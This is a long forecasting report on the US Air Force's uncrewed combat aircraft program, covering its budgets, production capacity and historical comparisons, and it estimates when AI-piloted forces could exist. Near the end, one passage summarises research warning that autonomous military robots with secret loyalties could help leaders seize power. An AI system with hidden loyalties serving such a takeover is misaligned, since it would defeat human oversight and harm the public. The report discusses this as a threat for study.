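These figures fit the older target well. Four annual budgets of $1.15 billion, from 2027 to 2030, would total $4.6 billion, enough for about 153 aircraft at $30 million each. The 2027 request therefore looks like the first payment on a fleet of 150. A fleet of 500 would cost $12.5 billion to $15 billion, far more than several budgets of that size would cover.

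Larger orders should lower the price. The labor needed to build each aircraft typically falls by 15 to 20 percent every time a manufacturer's total output doubles. At 15 percent, the 250th aircraft from a production line would take a little over half as much labor as the 20th. But labor is only part of the price. Forecast International reports that more than 90 percent of the YFQ-44A's components are commercially available, so Anduril buys much of the aircraft from companies that may already make those parts in quantity. Buying two designs also slows the fall in labor per aircraft, because each company builds only some of the total.

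### Factories and suppliers

The often-repeated figure of 150 aircraft a year is Anduril's claim about the maximum output of Arsenal-1, its new factory near Columbus, Ohio. An Anduril engineer told a conference in 2026 that the plant was already building prototypes and was "sized to deliver up to 150 vehicles per year", according to the aerospace engineering magazine Aerospace America (2026). *Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft*, in Manufacturing Business Technology, reports that after the June order Anduril said the line could build that many a year in its current configuration. Anduril also says it can rearrange or enlarge the line if demand surges, because everything on it is on wheels.

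Anduril's figure of up to 150 aircraft a year is a claim about maximum capacity. The Air Force hasn't ordered that many from Anduril, and nobody has publicly shown the line working at that rate. A factory that has built a handful of prototypes may have enough floor space and tools for 150 jets a year but not enough trained workers or parts. The claim would be more credible if Anduril first delivered, for instance, 10 finished aircraft in three months.

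General Atomics does not appear to have published a comparable figure. In October 2026 it chose Spirit Defense, a Boeing company, to help design and build the FQ-42's fuselage (Singsit, 2026, *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work*). *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the arrangement to the Air Force's rising demand over the next six years. The selection came less than six weeks after Meink's speech.

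The deal is encouraging because General Atomics is making practical preparations for a larger fleet. It also suggests that the company doubted it could build enough fuselages by itself, or at least build them cheaply enough. The benefit may take a while to arrive because Spirit will help design the fuselages as well as build them, and engineers will have to test any significant structural changes before the new fuselages go into service.

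Engines could be harder to get than fuselages. Army Recognition reports that the FQ-44 uses a single Williams FJ44-4M. Other versions of that engine power business jets, so a production line already exists, but civilian customers are also waiting for its output. If the Air Force split 175 aircraft a year evenly between the two types, Anduril would need almost 90 engines a year, plus spares.

### From 150 aircraft to 500

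Suppose the Air Force has 150 CCAs at the end of 2030 and wants 500 at the end of 2032. It would need (500 − 150) / 2, or 175 deliveries a year.

The requirement could be higher. If the 150 are aircraft on order, and 50 of them haven't been delivered, the Air Force would have to take delivery of 400 in two years, or 200 a year. It would also have to replace losses, since Meink's target is for aircraft in service. Losing 2 percent of the fleet each year to accidents would add about six or seven aircraft to the annual requirement.

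If Anduril built at its claimed capacity, General Atomics would need to build only 25 aircraft a year to meet the required rate. If the companies shared the work equally, each would build about 88 a year, or 59 percent of Anduril's claimed capacity. On paper, the two companies could come close to the required rate with their present plans.

Buying 175 CCAs a year at $25 million to $30 million each would cost $4.4 billion to $5.3 billion annually, roughly four to five times the 2027 request for CCA procurement and advance procurement. By comparison, the Air Force wants $7.4 billion in 2027 for 38 F-35s. It plans to buy 108 new aircraft that year, not counting CCAs, bombers and some small hand-launched drones.

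A buyer who seriously wanted 500 aircraft by 2032 would speed up before 2031. The table shows two illustrative ways to reach that total.

| Year | Deliveries if the fleet is only 150 at the end of 2030 | Deliveries with an earlier increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 20 |
| 2028 | 30 | 40 |
| 2029 | 50 | 80 |
| 2030 | 60 | 120 |
| 2031 | 175 | 120 |
| 2032 | 175 | 120 |
| **Total** | **500** | **500** |

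The earlier increase lowers the peak from 175 aircraft a year to 120, which is much easier for suppliers. The Air Force would have 260 aircraft by the end of 2030, which fits its older target, since officials always said "more than" 150.

An earlier start also requires earlier funding. If a CCA takes about a year to build after the Air Force pays for it, budgets through fiscal 2031 would have to fund nearly all of the 500. After the 2027 request, the Air Force would still need $11 billion to $14 billion over four years, or around $3 billion a year. The fiscal 2028 request, due in early 2027, will therefore be the first real test of Meink's target. A procurement request of $2 billion or more would show that the Air Force has started to pay for 500 aircraft. Another request for about $1 billion would suggest that it is still buying 150 and hoping for a large increase later.

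There is some reason to expect the second. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Air Force told Congress in 2025 that it wanted to buy 100 F-35s a year by 2030, but its long-term budget projections suggest it will request 48. CCAs may do better, because they are cheaper and Meink has made them a priority. But a speech doesn't commit the Air Force to any spending, and the Air Force will also be trying to pay for the F-47, new bombers and a new nuclear missile.

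### The fleet beside crewed fighters

In 2025 the Air Force said it would need 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035. In October 2026 it lowered the number to 1,509 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035*). If it reached that goal, 500 CCAs would equal about a third of the crewed force, and 1,000 would equal about two-thirds. It may well fall short, because it had only 1,098 fighters in May 2026 and the Congressional Budget Office expects the fleet to shrink until 2030 before it grows. With fewer crewed fighters, the same number of CCAs would make up a larger share of American airpower.

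The Air Force plans to pair two CCAs with each fighter, so 150 CCAs could accompany 75 fighters and 500 could accompany 250. It has only 185 F-22s, the first fighters that will direct CCAs. A fleet of 500 therefore makes sense only if other fighters can also direct them, pilots handle more than two each, operators on the ground direct some, or the Air Force keeps many in reserve.

Not all aircraft in service are ready to fly, either. In 2024 the Air Force's aircraft of all types were available 54 percent of the time on average. New CCAs should do much better, since the average age of that fleet was almost 32 years. But even at 75 percent availability, only 375 of 500 CCAs in service would be ready on a typical day.

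### What an emergency order could change

If war broke out or seemed close, Congress could remove the budget limit within weeks. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put military orders ahead of civilian ones and pay companies to expand their factories. That would directly help with the supply of a business-jet engine. The administration has asked to increase spending under this law from $1.3 billion in 2026 to $30.4 billion in 2027, according to the Department of War's procurement tables, *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026). But almost all of the increase depends on another special budget bill, and makers of missiles, ships and much else will compete with CCA suppliers for the money.

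The Second World War is a weak precedent for CCA production. The United States paid for more than 100,000 fighters, but they were propeller planes with manual controls. A CCA needs a jet engine, flight computers and secure data links. Fewer companies can make each of these, and a car factory can't switch to making jet engines in a few months.

If the government placed an emergency order in January 2027, the companies might deliver 30 aircraft that year, mostly from parts they already had or had ordered, and 110 in 2028 as suppliers expanded. If Anduril then reached its claimed 150 a year and General Atomics reached 75, the fleet would number 140 at the end of 2028 and 365 at the end of 2029, and would pass 500 in about August 2030, more than two years ahead of the official target. These production rates are guesses, and the totals leave out combat losses. At 225 deliveries a year, the fleet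 would stop growing if the enemy destroyed 19 aircraft a month.

An emergency order would therefore add very few aircraft in time for a war in 2027, but many more in time for one in 2030. The Air Force could shorten this delay without waiting for a crisis by buying engines and other parts that take a long time to make now, which would cost far less than buying finished jets. The $150 million for advance procurement pays for a little of this.

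For now, money limits production more than anything else. The 2027 request would buy 30 to 40 aircraft, about a quarter of what Anduril says its factory alone could build. If Congress tripled the budget, the companies would probably run short of engines, electronics or skilled workers before final assembly space. Army Recognition reports that Air Force leaders increasingly see building the aircraft at scale, more than the technology, as the program's main problem. That fits the evidence on the airframes, but much about the mission autonomy is still unproven.

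Missiles may limit what the fleet can do in a war more than aircraft production does. Loading 500 CCAs with two AIM-120s each would take 1,000 missiles. If every aircraft flew one mission a day and fired both missiles on one mission in five, the fleet would use 200 a day, or 6,000 in a month. Crewed fighters need the same missiles. Senate appropriators wrote in November that military operations in 2026 had exposed the "insufficient depth" of American munitions stocks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes $40.6 billion for long-term contracts to raise production of nine munitions, including the AIM-120.

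The Air Force can also widen its choice of weapons in an emergency. Aerospace America reports that the office that approves weapons for its fighters now accepts an "80% solution" when a unit has an urgent need, instead of testing until almost no doubt remains. The office could clear a CCA to carry a different missile sooner, at some risk to the aircraft, but that doesn't help if the substitute is also scarce.

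## Checking the schedule against other aircraft programs

CCA reached its first flight and its first missile shot sooner than almost any comparable program. Other aircraft programs have also started quickly, and their later progress indicates how much a quick start matters. The table gives the same three intervals, in years, for each program.

| Program | Contract to first flight | First flight to first weapon release | Contract to IOC |
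|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (US) | 1.3 | 0.7 for the YFQ-44A, 1.2 for the YFQ-42A | Not reached |
| F-35 (US, crewed) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 13.8, for the Marine Corps |
| MQ-1 Predator (US) | 0.5 | 6.6 | About 11 |
| X-45A (US) | About 4, from the start of joint work | 1.8 | Never fielded |
| X-47B (US) | 3 to 4 | Never armed | Never fielded |
| MQ-25 (US tanker) | 7.7 | Unarmed | 10.5, if the current date holds |
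| MQ-28 (Australia) | About 2, from its public unveiling | 4.8 | First operational aircraft due at the end of 2026 |
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | About 1.4, from its public unveiling | About 3 | No confirmed date |
| GJ-11 (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The F-35 took about four times as long as CCA to fly and eight times as long to release a weapon. Of the other aircraft in the table, only the Predator flew sooner after its contract, and none released a weapon as soon after its first flight. But none of the American or Australian uncrewed jets in the table has reached IOC, although the first of them flew in 2002.

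### The Predator and the F-35

General Atomics won the Predator contract in January 1994 and flew the aircraft that July. It moved this quickly by adapting a drone it already made, the Gnat 750. By the summer of 1995, Predators were flying surveillance missions over Bosnia.

A Predator first launched a missile in flight in February 2001, but engineering took up little of the six-and-a-half-year wait. For most of that time, nobody with a budget had asked for an armed Predator. The Air Force decided to arm the aircraft only in 2000, and the work then took less than a year, even though government lawyers had to settle whether an armed drone would break a 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles. Armed Predators were fighting in Afghanistan by October 2001. The Air Force asked for an armed CCA from the start, which probably explains much of CCA's lead in this column.

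The Predator also shows that an aircraft can enter combat well before it reaches initial operational capability (IOC). The Air Force dates IOC for the armed version to March 2005, more than three years after it first went into combat. A forecaster who used IOC to date the start of drone warfare would have been more than three years late.

The F-35 had the opposite problem. Its first squadron was officially ready almost nine years before the aircraft was finished. The Marine Corps declared IOC in July 2015 with interim software that supported only some of the planned weapons. The final phase of the original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). CCA could follow the same path, since the Air Force intends to start with a minimum viable version of the mission autonomy.

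The F-35's development schedule is an easy benchmark. The F-35 is a stealthy crewed fighter in three versions, one of which lands vertically, so a program for a small uncrewed jet should easily beat that schedule.

### The MQ-25, which also started fast

The Navy's MQ-25 is a better comparison because it is an uncrewed jet that the Pentagon is buying now. It will refuel fighters from aircraft carriers.

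Boeing won the MQ-25 development contract in August 2018. Its company-owned demonstrator, T1, first flew in September 2019 and refueled another aircraft in 2021. T1's first flight came about 13 months after the contract, three months sooner than CCA's. But the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) notes that T1 lacked features of the aircraft the Navy was buying. The Navy had planned to fly the first of those aircraft in 2021, but it didn't fly until April 25, 2026.

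The MQ-25 looked like one of the fastest programs in years until Boeing had to build the real aircraft. Whether CCA will have the same problem depends on how closely its prototypes match the production jets. The Air Force asked for "production representative" prototypes, and Anduril says it built its own with production tooling. If both companies delivered what the Air Force asked for, CCA should avoid most of the gap the MQ-25 had between the prototype and the real aircraft. But General Atomics brought in another company to help design the FQ-42's fuselage, which raises some doubt about how closely that aircraft's prototype matches the production version.

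The MQ-25's delay had little to do with autonomy. Program officials told GAO that Boeing struggled to qualify parts and to build the first test aircraft, including testing its wiring. A machinists' strike in 2025 then delayed test-aircraft production by an estimated seven months. Software accounts for just over 1 percent of the program's cost, and by January 2026 it met at least three-quarters of the current requirements.

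The MQ-25's software was on time but its airframes were late, and the same could happen to CCA. Some of the MQ-25's difficulties are specific to that aircraft, which has to survive catapult launches and costs about $256 million, more than eight times the target for a CCA. But problems with wiring and parts, as well as strikes, can delay production at any factory, including those building CCA.

The MQ-25's date for initial operational capability has slipped repeatedly. Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) gives the original date as 2024, while the Congressional Research Service's account implies 2025. The Navy now projects February 2029. Even that looks tight, because Boeing expects to deliver the first production aircraft in 2029, according to Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. To meet the February date, the Navy would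 need some of those aircraft in the first weeks of the year, or have to count test aircraft toward the milestone.

The Navy approved production of the MQ-25A in May 2026, a month after its first flight, though development testing will continue until early 2028. Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) reports that in September the Navy ordered three aircraft, and parts for later ones, for $562 million. The Navy originally planned to base the production decision on tests up to and including the first trials at sea. After production delays, it decided in December 2022 to use data from Boeing's demonstrator instead, according to DOT&E.

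The Air Force did something similar with the T-7, a training jet. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* reports that the service decided to start production in April 2026, although most development testing will run until April 2028.

On the MQ-25 and T-7 schedules, development testing continues for about two years after the decision to produce. Ordering CCAs before they had fired a live missile was therefore fairly normal, so the order is a weaker sign of maturity than it first appears.

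### Two combat drones that flew well and went nowhere

In the early 2000s, the X-45A did much of what CCA is doing now. Boeing built two for a program run by DARPA and the Air Force, and the first flew on May 22, 2002. In March 2004, one dropped an inert bomb from 35,000 feet and hit within inches of a truck, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*. That August, one person controlled both aircraft in flight at the same time.

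Expectations at the time were similar to today's. Boeing (2002) planned an exercise in fiscal 2006 in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft would operate together, and expected a first operational system toward the end of the decade. Norris, reporting on the first flight for FlightGlobal, wrote that work on up to 14 production-standard aircraft would start in 2006. Some 20 years later, Emerald Flag is roughly the exercise Boeing planned.

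The program lost its sponsors without having failed technically. The Air Force gave higher priority to a new long-range bomber. In December 2002 the Pentagon merged the Air Force's effort with a Navy one. DARPA took over management in October 2003, a joint Air Force and Navy office replaced DARPA two years later, and in February 2006 the Pentagon made it a Navy program, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

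Northrop Grumman won its contract for the X-47B under the Navy program in 2007 and flew the aircraft in February 2011. The first phase of flight testing took 16 flights instead of the planned 49, according to Aviation Week's *X-47B*. The X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in July 2013 and refueled in the air in April 2015, both firsts for an aircraft of its kind.

By then the Navy was debating whether a successor should mainly do surveillance or strike, and GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* attributes delays to that debate. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* shows that the Navy wanted an aircraft for "highly contested" airspace in 2011, but by 2013 was asking for one that would operate mostly in uncontested airspace. In 2016 it gave up on a combat drone and asked for a tanker, which became the MQ-25. That unarmed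 aircraft is expected in 2029, 30 years after the effort to put an armed drone on carriers began.

The Navy's indecision is the documented reason the X-47B program ended, but immature technology may have contributed. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Chronicle of the Salty Dogs* suggests that the aircraft's core technologies may not have been ready for autonomous combat. Its best-known achievements were launches, landings and refueling, which are mostly flight autonomy. Nobody funded tests of whether its software could fight, so nobody found out. If the drone had won mock battles, the Navy would probably have found it harder to ask for a tanker instead.

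CCA is more secure as a program than either earlier aircraft was. It has a production order and two builders, and the Air Force agrees on what the first aircraft are for. The argument over whether Increment 2 should be cheap enough to lose or a better aircraft meant to be kept looks more like the Navy's old debate, and a change of leadership or budget pressure from the F-47 could prolong it.

Programs also fail for technical reasons. GAO reports that in April 2026 the Space Force ended its program for a new, mostly software-based control system for GPS satellites, after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

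### Australia and Turkey

The MQ-28 first flew in February 2021 and hit a target drone with an AIM-120 missile on December 8, 2025. Boeing says the team integrated and fired the weapon in under eight months (ASDNews, *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat*). If so, the weapon work took at most about a seventh of the 57 months between first flight and shot. As with the Predator, most of the interval probably reflects when the customer wanted a weapon rather than how long it takes to fit one.

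The shot was a more complete test than either CCA firing, because the missile had to find and destroy a real aircraft. But the MQ-28 relied on two crewed aircraft. According to Defense-Aerospace (2025), an F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar plane authorized the attack. The MQ-28 adjusted its position and fired.

Australia then committed about A$1.4 billion to its collaborative aircraft plans, including six more operational MQ-28s. It expected the first operational aircraft, from an earlier order, by the end of 2026, almost six years after the MQ-28 first flew. So an air force can have a flying, armed prototype and still be years from a fleet, particularly if it orders fewer than ten aircraft at a time.

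Turkey's Kizilelma is the fastest of the foreign programs for which there are reasonable dates. The drone maker Baykar showed the design in 2021, flew the aircraft in December 2022 and reported hitting an aerial target with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile in late November 2025. Baykar says the jet's own radar tracked the target. That would be a harder task than the MQ-28's, but the main source is the company selling the aircraft.

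No CCA aircraft has destroyed a flying target yet, so the table has no CCA time for that stricter test. The YFQ-44A would match the Kizilelma's three years if it destroyed one by the fall of 2028, so CCA may keep its lead on this test too.

### What China has shown

China's GJ-11 is a stealthy flying wing, similar in shape to the X-47B. Leaked photographs and press reports put the first flight of its prototype in November 2013. Almost all public information about it since then comes from parades and state media. China paraded the GJ-11 through Beijing in October 2019 and again in September 2025, when several other uncrewed combat jets also appeared. In November 2025, official footage showed a GJ-11 flying with a J-20, China's best-known stealth fighter.

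None of this evidence fills in the table, because there is no public contract date, no independently confirmed weapon release and no declaration that a unit is ready. An aircraft on a truck may be a working jet, an early prototype or a model. Official footage can show that two aircraft flew near each other, but not whether the J-20 pilot was directing the other aircraft.

Commercial satellite images from 2025 appeared to show GJ-11s at an air base in Tibet. This is better evidence, because an air force has less reason to keep mock-ups at a remote airfield. If those aircraft belonged to a working unit, China took about 12 years after the first flight to field the GJ-11, longer than the F-35 took. If they were there for trials, fielding it will take even longer.

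The newer designs in the 2025 parade are harder to judge. The parade shows that China is spending money on several designs at once, but neither the parade nor the lack of published tests proves whether China is ahead or behind. How quickly it can make these designs useful is unknown, so a forecast should give a wide range.

### The Pentagon's average

GAO's July 2026 assessment gives the broadest base rate. Its average of more than 12 years combines actual and projected times. Of the 75 programs in the portfolio, 43 have reached initial operational capability (IOC), taking an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached IOC and are projected to take an average of 149 months, or about 12.4 years. The other 15 have no public date.

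The eleven-year average is the better number for a forecaster because it comes from programs that finished. It would put CCA's initial operational capability (IOC) in 2035, counting from the prototype contracts in April 2024. Nobody close to the program expects it to take that long, and it probably won't, because the average includes submarines, satellites and missiles, and CCA has already flown and fired a weapon.

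It is harder to predict how much of its early lead CCA will keep. A typical program might need five years to reach first flight and six more to reach IOC, though this split is only an assumption. CCA took 1.3 years to reach first flight, in August 2025. If it now slows to the typical pace, it will reach IOC in 2031. If it stays ahead by the same proportion, it will need only about 1.6 more years and reach IOC in the spring of 2027, before the deadline for the mission autonomy. The Air Force's hopes therefore depend on CCA keeping nearly all of its lead.

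Other programs have rarely moved quickly from first flight to operational use. The Predator flew within six months but took another decade to reach initial operational capability. The MQ-25's demonstrator flew within about a year of the contract, and the Navy will wait almost ten more years for a usable tanker. The MQ-28 took about two years to fly and almost six more to approach its first operational aircraft. In each case, most of the time was spent after the first flight, making the aircraft usable by a unit.

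Two things suggest CCA will do better. It has missed public dates by weeks, whereas the MQ-25's first flight was about five years late. It also separates the risky software from the airframe, which GAO's evidence on fast-track programs suggests is helpful.

GAO rates technology on a nine-level scale and generally counts it as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, entered the fast track with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. A program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber also began on the fast track but now expects to take 14 years to provide a first capability. Of the eight programs GAO examined that remain on the fast track, seven still have immature technology.

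CCA has something in common with both groups. Its airframes are simple and have flown many times, so they resemble the F-15EX. Its mission autonomy has also flown, but nobody has publicly tested it against jamming or a live opponent trying to win, so rating it at level 7 would be generous.

### No entry for CCA

GAO's assessment has separate entries for a dozen Air Force programs but none for CCA. CCA's size can't be the reason, because a program normally counts as major if it will spend more than $1 billion on research and development, and the Air Force has requested more than that for CCA in 2027 alone.

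Nothing public about CCA is comparable to the MQ-25's two-page entry, which reports that the cost per aircraft rose 4 percent in a year, that five problems with obsolete components remain, and that testing against cyberattack won't finish until October 2028. The entry also gives the program's explanation for each delay.

Despite the missing entry, GAO may have reviewed CCA in a report that isn't public. In June 2026, it published an unclassified version of a report on the Navy's autonomous systems that it had completed in secret the year before, according to *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026). Congress could be reading a similar report on CCA now, and a forecaster outside government would have no way to know.

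Uneven public scrutiny also distorts the comparison. The MQ-25 looks troubled partly because GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general and its test office have all published accounts of its problems. CCA may have fewer problems, or it may only have had less scrutiny. Comparing the programs' dates is therefore safer than comparing their known problems.

GAO found that over the past year, eight programs delayed the tests and reviews that lead up to IOC without officially moving IOC by a year or more. Because these intermediate milestones tend to slip first, the choice of software vendors and the start of deliveries are better indicators of CCA's progress than official statements about IOC. An entry for CCA in GAO's 2027 assessment would be more useful still.

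### Which programs get compared

People discuss CCA as a benchmark because the program has moved quickly. If it had stalled in 2024, they would be discussing something else, so its speed is less informative than it seems about how soon AI-piloted forces could exist.

Suppose ten countries and companies each start an uncrewed combat jet, and each has a 20 percent chance of flying within 18 months because of favorable circumstances, such as a suitable design left over from an earlier project. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, so one fast program would be very likely even if the typical program had not become any faster. Both CCA types flew in about 18 months or less, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a general speedup, but they shared a customer, a budget and modest requirements. A quick Increment 2, or a quick program in another country, would be much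 stronger evidence.

The table is biased toward aircraft famous enough to have well-known dates. It omits designs that companies quietly dropped before anyone saw them fly, as well as secret programs, some of which may have succeeded. GAO's average of 11 years leaves out programs that never reached IOC, so it understates the risk of starting a program. But GAO covers only the most expensive programs, and cheaper ones may well move faster.

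These biases don't all skew the estimate in the same direction, and there isn't enough data to correct for them. They are a reason to give the fast and slow cases similar weight instead of treating the pace of CCA's first two years as the new norm.

### Why Ukraine is a different benchmark

Even CCA looks slow compared with drone development in Ukraine. Ukrainian workshops have taken small attack drones from idea to front line in months, and the country built more than a million in 2024, many for a few hundred dollars each. After units report what failed, a revised version can arrive within weeks. Someone who uses this pace as the benchmark might conclude that an AI-piloted air force is a year or two away.

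Most of these drones are quadcopters that carry a small explosive charge, fly 10 or 20 kilometers, and need no runway. For the price of one CCA, an army could buy about 60,000 of them at $500 each, but none could catch a fighter or cross the Taiwan Strait. If a third of them fail on the way to their targets, the unit sends more. A CCA costs tens of millions of dollars and flies armed near crewed aircraft, so the Air Force has to find most of its faults before a war, through slower and more expensive testing.

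The software also does a different job. A person steers most Ukrainian attack drones through a video link. Some drones carry software that takes over for the last few hundred meters and follows a target the person has already picked, so the drone can hit it even if jamming cuts the link. This autonomy is useful, and armies are using it in combat at a scale CCA won't approach for years. But following a vehicle for a few seconds is much easier than managing a fight between several jets.

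Ukraine still shows how fast software can improve when users are in combat every day and lost drones are cheap to replace, conditions that a long war might partly create for CCA. It also shows how governments behave when jamming makes human control difficult. Within a few years of the full-scale invasion, Ukraine and Russia had both adopted software that finishes an attack without a link to the operator. For a force of jets, Ukraine is therefore a better guide to how quickly the rules on human control might loosen than to how quickly anyone could build the aircraft.

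## Estimating when AI-piloted forces could exist

The best-known forecasts of very advanced AI predict armies of robots within months of a breakthrough, while CCA suggests that even a quick weapons program takes years. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasts are mainly about software and CCA is mainly evidence about the time needed to manufacture aircraft and form military units. An estimate of when AI-piloted forces could exist needs to draw on both.

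### What AI forecasts assume about weapons

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, although their median dates were later, and said the pace could be up to about five times slower or faster.

In the scenario, the Pentagon buys more AI for hacking, data analysis and research in late 2026, but "integration is slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". By February 2027, officials care most about cyberwarfare, because thousands of copies of one AI can look for weaknesses at once.

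New weapons come in 2028. In the ending where AI development continues at full speed, an AI promises the US military weapons that can resist China's "within a few months", and commanders put aside "their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop". By the end of 2028, special economic zones are making a million robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year. In 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones and new missile interceptors.

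The other ending, in which development slows down, explains the manufacturing in more detail. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting 10 percent of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Conversion begins in February 2028, a small robot army exists by May, and output is projected to reach a million machines of all kinds a month by the middle of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that no country has converted factories this fast, but they find it plausible because superintelligent AIs would direct every worker and follow up with every supplier.

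These dates are for robots and weapons in general. Neither ending follows a single aircraft through design, testing, production and training, so neither gives a schedule to compare with CCA's. But in the scenario, physical work is the constraint once AI is producing the designs.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since revised its dates. It now forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. One of the three forecasters is more cautious and gives it a 60 percent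 chance of arriving by January 2030.

Stretching the whole scenario in the same way, from its publication in April 2025, would move the date for producing a million robots a month from the end of 2028 to between mid-2029 and mid-2030. This is a rough guide, since factories may not be delayed in proportion to software. The update forecasts what AI will be able to do if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", and gives no dates for weapons.

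The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with the delay, the economy would roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gets a similar growth rate using a different method. Its *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes an estimate based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. By this estimate, the economy could double about once a year if labor were free, even with heavy regulation. If CCA production doubled annually from 225 a year, it would still take three years to reach 1,800 a year.

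Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them, including autonomous military robots with secret loyalties. Forethought worries most about AI that would surpass top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. For the danger of leaders replacing soldiers, the important date is when machines could do soldiers' work in large numbers, and CCA is a poor guide to that date because a jet can't guard a building or arrest anyone.

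In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, and compares that pace with a real weapons program, the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines. Before the last submarine first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's life. This is a thought experiment, and somebody would still have to build the sensors, but it shows how far knowledge could get ahead of equipment.

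### The slowest track sets the date

Aircraft, software and trained units advance at the same time, so adding up their durations would count the same months more than once. The force is usable when the last of them is ready. If *A* is the date when enough aircraft have arrived, *u* is the time a unit then needs to train with them, and *S* is the date when the software is good enough, the force exists at

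T = max(A + u, S).

For example, if the aircraft arrive in April 2028, the unit then needs six months, and the software is ready in December 2027, the estimate is October 2028. Finishing the software a year earlier would not change that date.

An AI-piloted force needs aircraft, software and training to all be ready, so a forecaster who takes the latest of their three median dates will usually be too early. Suppose each has an even chance of being ready by a certain date, and their delays are independent. The chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5³, or one in eight. For even odds overall, each would need a chance of about 79 percent. Shared delays reduce this effect.

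A force that fights without continuous direction also needs permission to do so. A government could grant permission in days, so waiting for it would delay the force only if everything else were ready.

### Three cases and their assumptions

In the first case, the program goes as planned. In the second, an emergency order in January 2027 uses the full capacity of the existing factories. In the third, from January 2027, advanced AI halves the time for design and testing, but factories, budgets and training stay as planned.

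Software development is the hardest part to estimate in months, but research on AI dogfighting gives a rough rate. Between the AlphaDogfight trials in 2020 and the intercepts of April 2026, the software progressed to flying a real aircraft, then to facing a real opponent, and then to using a real sensor. These three steps took about 66 months, an average of 22 months each.

For CCAs, the natural starting point is October 2026, when several flew in formation using long-range tactics. A fleet that matters in a major war would need three more steps: finding targets with its own sensors, fighting live opponents who are trying to win, and coping with jamming and deception. A force without continuous direction would need perhaps two more: choosing its own goals in an unscripted mission, and then doing so for days without a communications link.

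| Assumption | As planned | Emergency order | Faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 10 to 20 aircraft in 2027, 150 in total during 2030, 500 by the end of 2032 | 30 in 2027, 110 in 2028, then 225 a year | As planned |
| Training after the aircraft arrive | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Each software step | 22 months | About 15 months | 11 months |
| Combat losses | None | None | None |

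The emergency case assumes that more test flights and more urgency shorten each software step by a third, which is a guess. The delivery figures come from the earlier illustrative schedules for the planned program and for an emergency.

### The four milestones

The United States has already reached milestone 1, a demonstration. A country that starts with a new design would need four to seven years just to reach a first flight, or two to three and a half years if AI halved that time.

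The estimate for milestone 2 assumes that a first operational unit has 20 aircraft. Under the plan, the twentieth arrives between the end of 2027 and April 2028. The Air Force chooses its main software supplier in summer 2027, and integration would take a few more months, until about the end of the year. Training finishes last, between July and October 2028.

The 2027 deliveries are the least certain part of that calculation, because they depend on aircraft that the companies began building before Congress had funded the first lot. If none arrives until spring 2028 and the companies then build 30 a year, the unit would be ready in mid-2029. In an emergency, the twentieth aircraft could arrive by September 2027, and by December a unit could fight with whichever software worked best. Faster AI development would not make the unit ready sooner, because the software is already due before the unit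 is.

The date of Milestone 3, a fleet that matters, depends on how many aircraft the fleet needs. The Air Force could have 150 aircraft with trained crews between mid-2030 and mid-2031, but if each software step takes 22 months, the software for a major war would not be ready until spring 2032. Faster AI could bring the software forward to late summer 2029, and the date would then depend on the aircraft and crews. If the fleet needs 500 aircraft, production would finish after the software even at the ordinary pace of 22 months a step, so faster AI would not bring the milestone forward.

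The software for milestone 4 would be ready at the end of 2035 on the planned schedule, at the end of 2032 in an emergency, and in mid-2031 with faster AI. In that last case, the Air Force would have 150 to 260 aircraft with trained crews. All three dates assume government permission. If the present rule on human authority stays in force, the United States will not reach milestone 4, however good the software is.

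A narrower version could come much sooner. Software that attacks anything flying in a closed zone over the ocean needs working sensors but little judgment. In an emergency, it might be ready in 2028 or 2029, on perhaps 30 to 200 aircraft.

The table gives the calculated dates, with wider ranges in parentheses. The ranges are judgments, meant to contain the actual date about four times in five if the case's assumptions hold.

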